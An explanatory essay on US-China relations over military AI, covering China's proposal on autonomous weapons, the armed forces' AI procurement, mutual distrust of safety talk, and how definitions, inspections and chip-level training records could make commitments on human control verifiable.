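In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. Hardly any general would want a weapon of the unacceptable kind. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as people could stop them, so a drone that chose its own targets might qualify if it could be stopped and was used in line with the laws of war.

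China has also been selective about which international statements on military AI it supports. It supported a general call for responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, but did not join the roughly 60 countries that backed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024. Neither China nor the United States signed the next statement, in Spain in February 2026.

#### What the armed forces are doing

China's 2019 defence white paper said war was becoming "intelligentised", meaning that AI would shape how armies gather information, decide and fight. In October 2025 Reuters described procurement notices, patents and research papers on robot dogs, drone swarms that track targets, and military uses of DeepSeek's models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek to provide combat support by itself. Much of this evidence shows only what the armed forces want, because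 a system they order may never work or reach soldiers.

None of it clearly breaks China's stated policy, partly because the policy forbids little. The armed forces also have their own reasons to keep control, since the Party insists on absolute command of the military. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found that defence experts worried about unreliable systems and accidental escalation.

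A war over Taiwan would be the hardest test of human control, because both sides would jam radio signals. A drone that loses contact with its operator can turn back or continue the attack by itself. Any strong form of human control requires it to turn back, but a commander on either side who is losing will be tempted to let it continue. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each strike.

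### Why each side distrusts the other's talk of safety

Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Chinese officials and state media similarly accused Amodei of fear-mongering for America's benefit.

Both governments have some reason to suspect a trick. A slowdown that both countries observed would preserve the American lead, while a slowdown by American companies alone would let China catch up. Neither government can be sure in advance which it would get.

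Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators had predicted before the September summit that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI. Washington did so with new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent then said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to achieve safety by staying ahead of China, which gives China little reason to help.

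American officials know that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so they may suspect him of using safety to get them. They also remember that China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. If China broke off talks on AI over a similar dispute, the incident channel might be unavailable just when both countries needed it.

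In Shenzhen, Xi repeated his call for cooperation on AI after Washington tightened the chip controls. This suggests that China wants the talks for their own sake, but the evidence is weak because Xi gave up nothing by repeating the call.

### What a verifiable commitment would need

The AI statements since Bletchley lack the definitions and inspections each side would need to verify whether the other has kept its promises. There are also no agreed consequences for breaking those promises.

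#### Definitions

The two governments would first have to agree on what they were promising. "AI always remains under human control" could mean that an operator approves every action, or only that an operator can shut the system down. A better promise would specify an action and who must approve it, for instance that no AI system may release a weapon against people unless an officer has approved that target within the past hour. Critics could object to the one-hour limit, but everyone would know what counted as a violation.

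#### Inspection

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile plant. The inspections worked because missiles are large and have to leave by the gate. But the human approval step in a drone is software, which an army could remove within minutes after inspectors left. Some arms-control researchers have suggested that weapons keep a sealed record of each human approval, which a government could open after a disputed strike. Armies would dislike this because the records could also reveal their tactics.

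Limits on training the most powerful models may be easier to check. Training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so the data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were computing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. An inspector could later repeat a small part of the training and check that the result matched the next snapshot. The developer would have to keep accurate records of the whole run, and both countries would have to trust the equipment used to check those records.

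Amodei asked the UN Security Council in September to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify them. This order makes political sense, but the ban would be very hard to verify because a small team with a downloaded model could break it in an ordinary laboratory.

#### Consequences

No court could punish either government for breaking its commitments. When one great power breaks a promise, the other usually responds by abandoning its own, as the United States did in 2019 when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it. This threat deters cheating only if each side values the other's restraint, and so far neither has promised to give up anything it wanted to do with AI.

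Some useful agreements don't need most of this. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 needed no inspectors, because each navy could see the other's ships. An incident channel wouldn't need them either, because the two governments could test it every month and each would soon notice if the other stopped answering.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they did agree in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human decision, they could publish that commitment in Miami, in English and Chinese. Compliance would still be impossible to verify, but each government would know what the other had promised.
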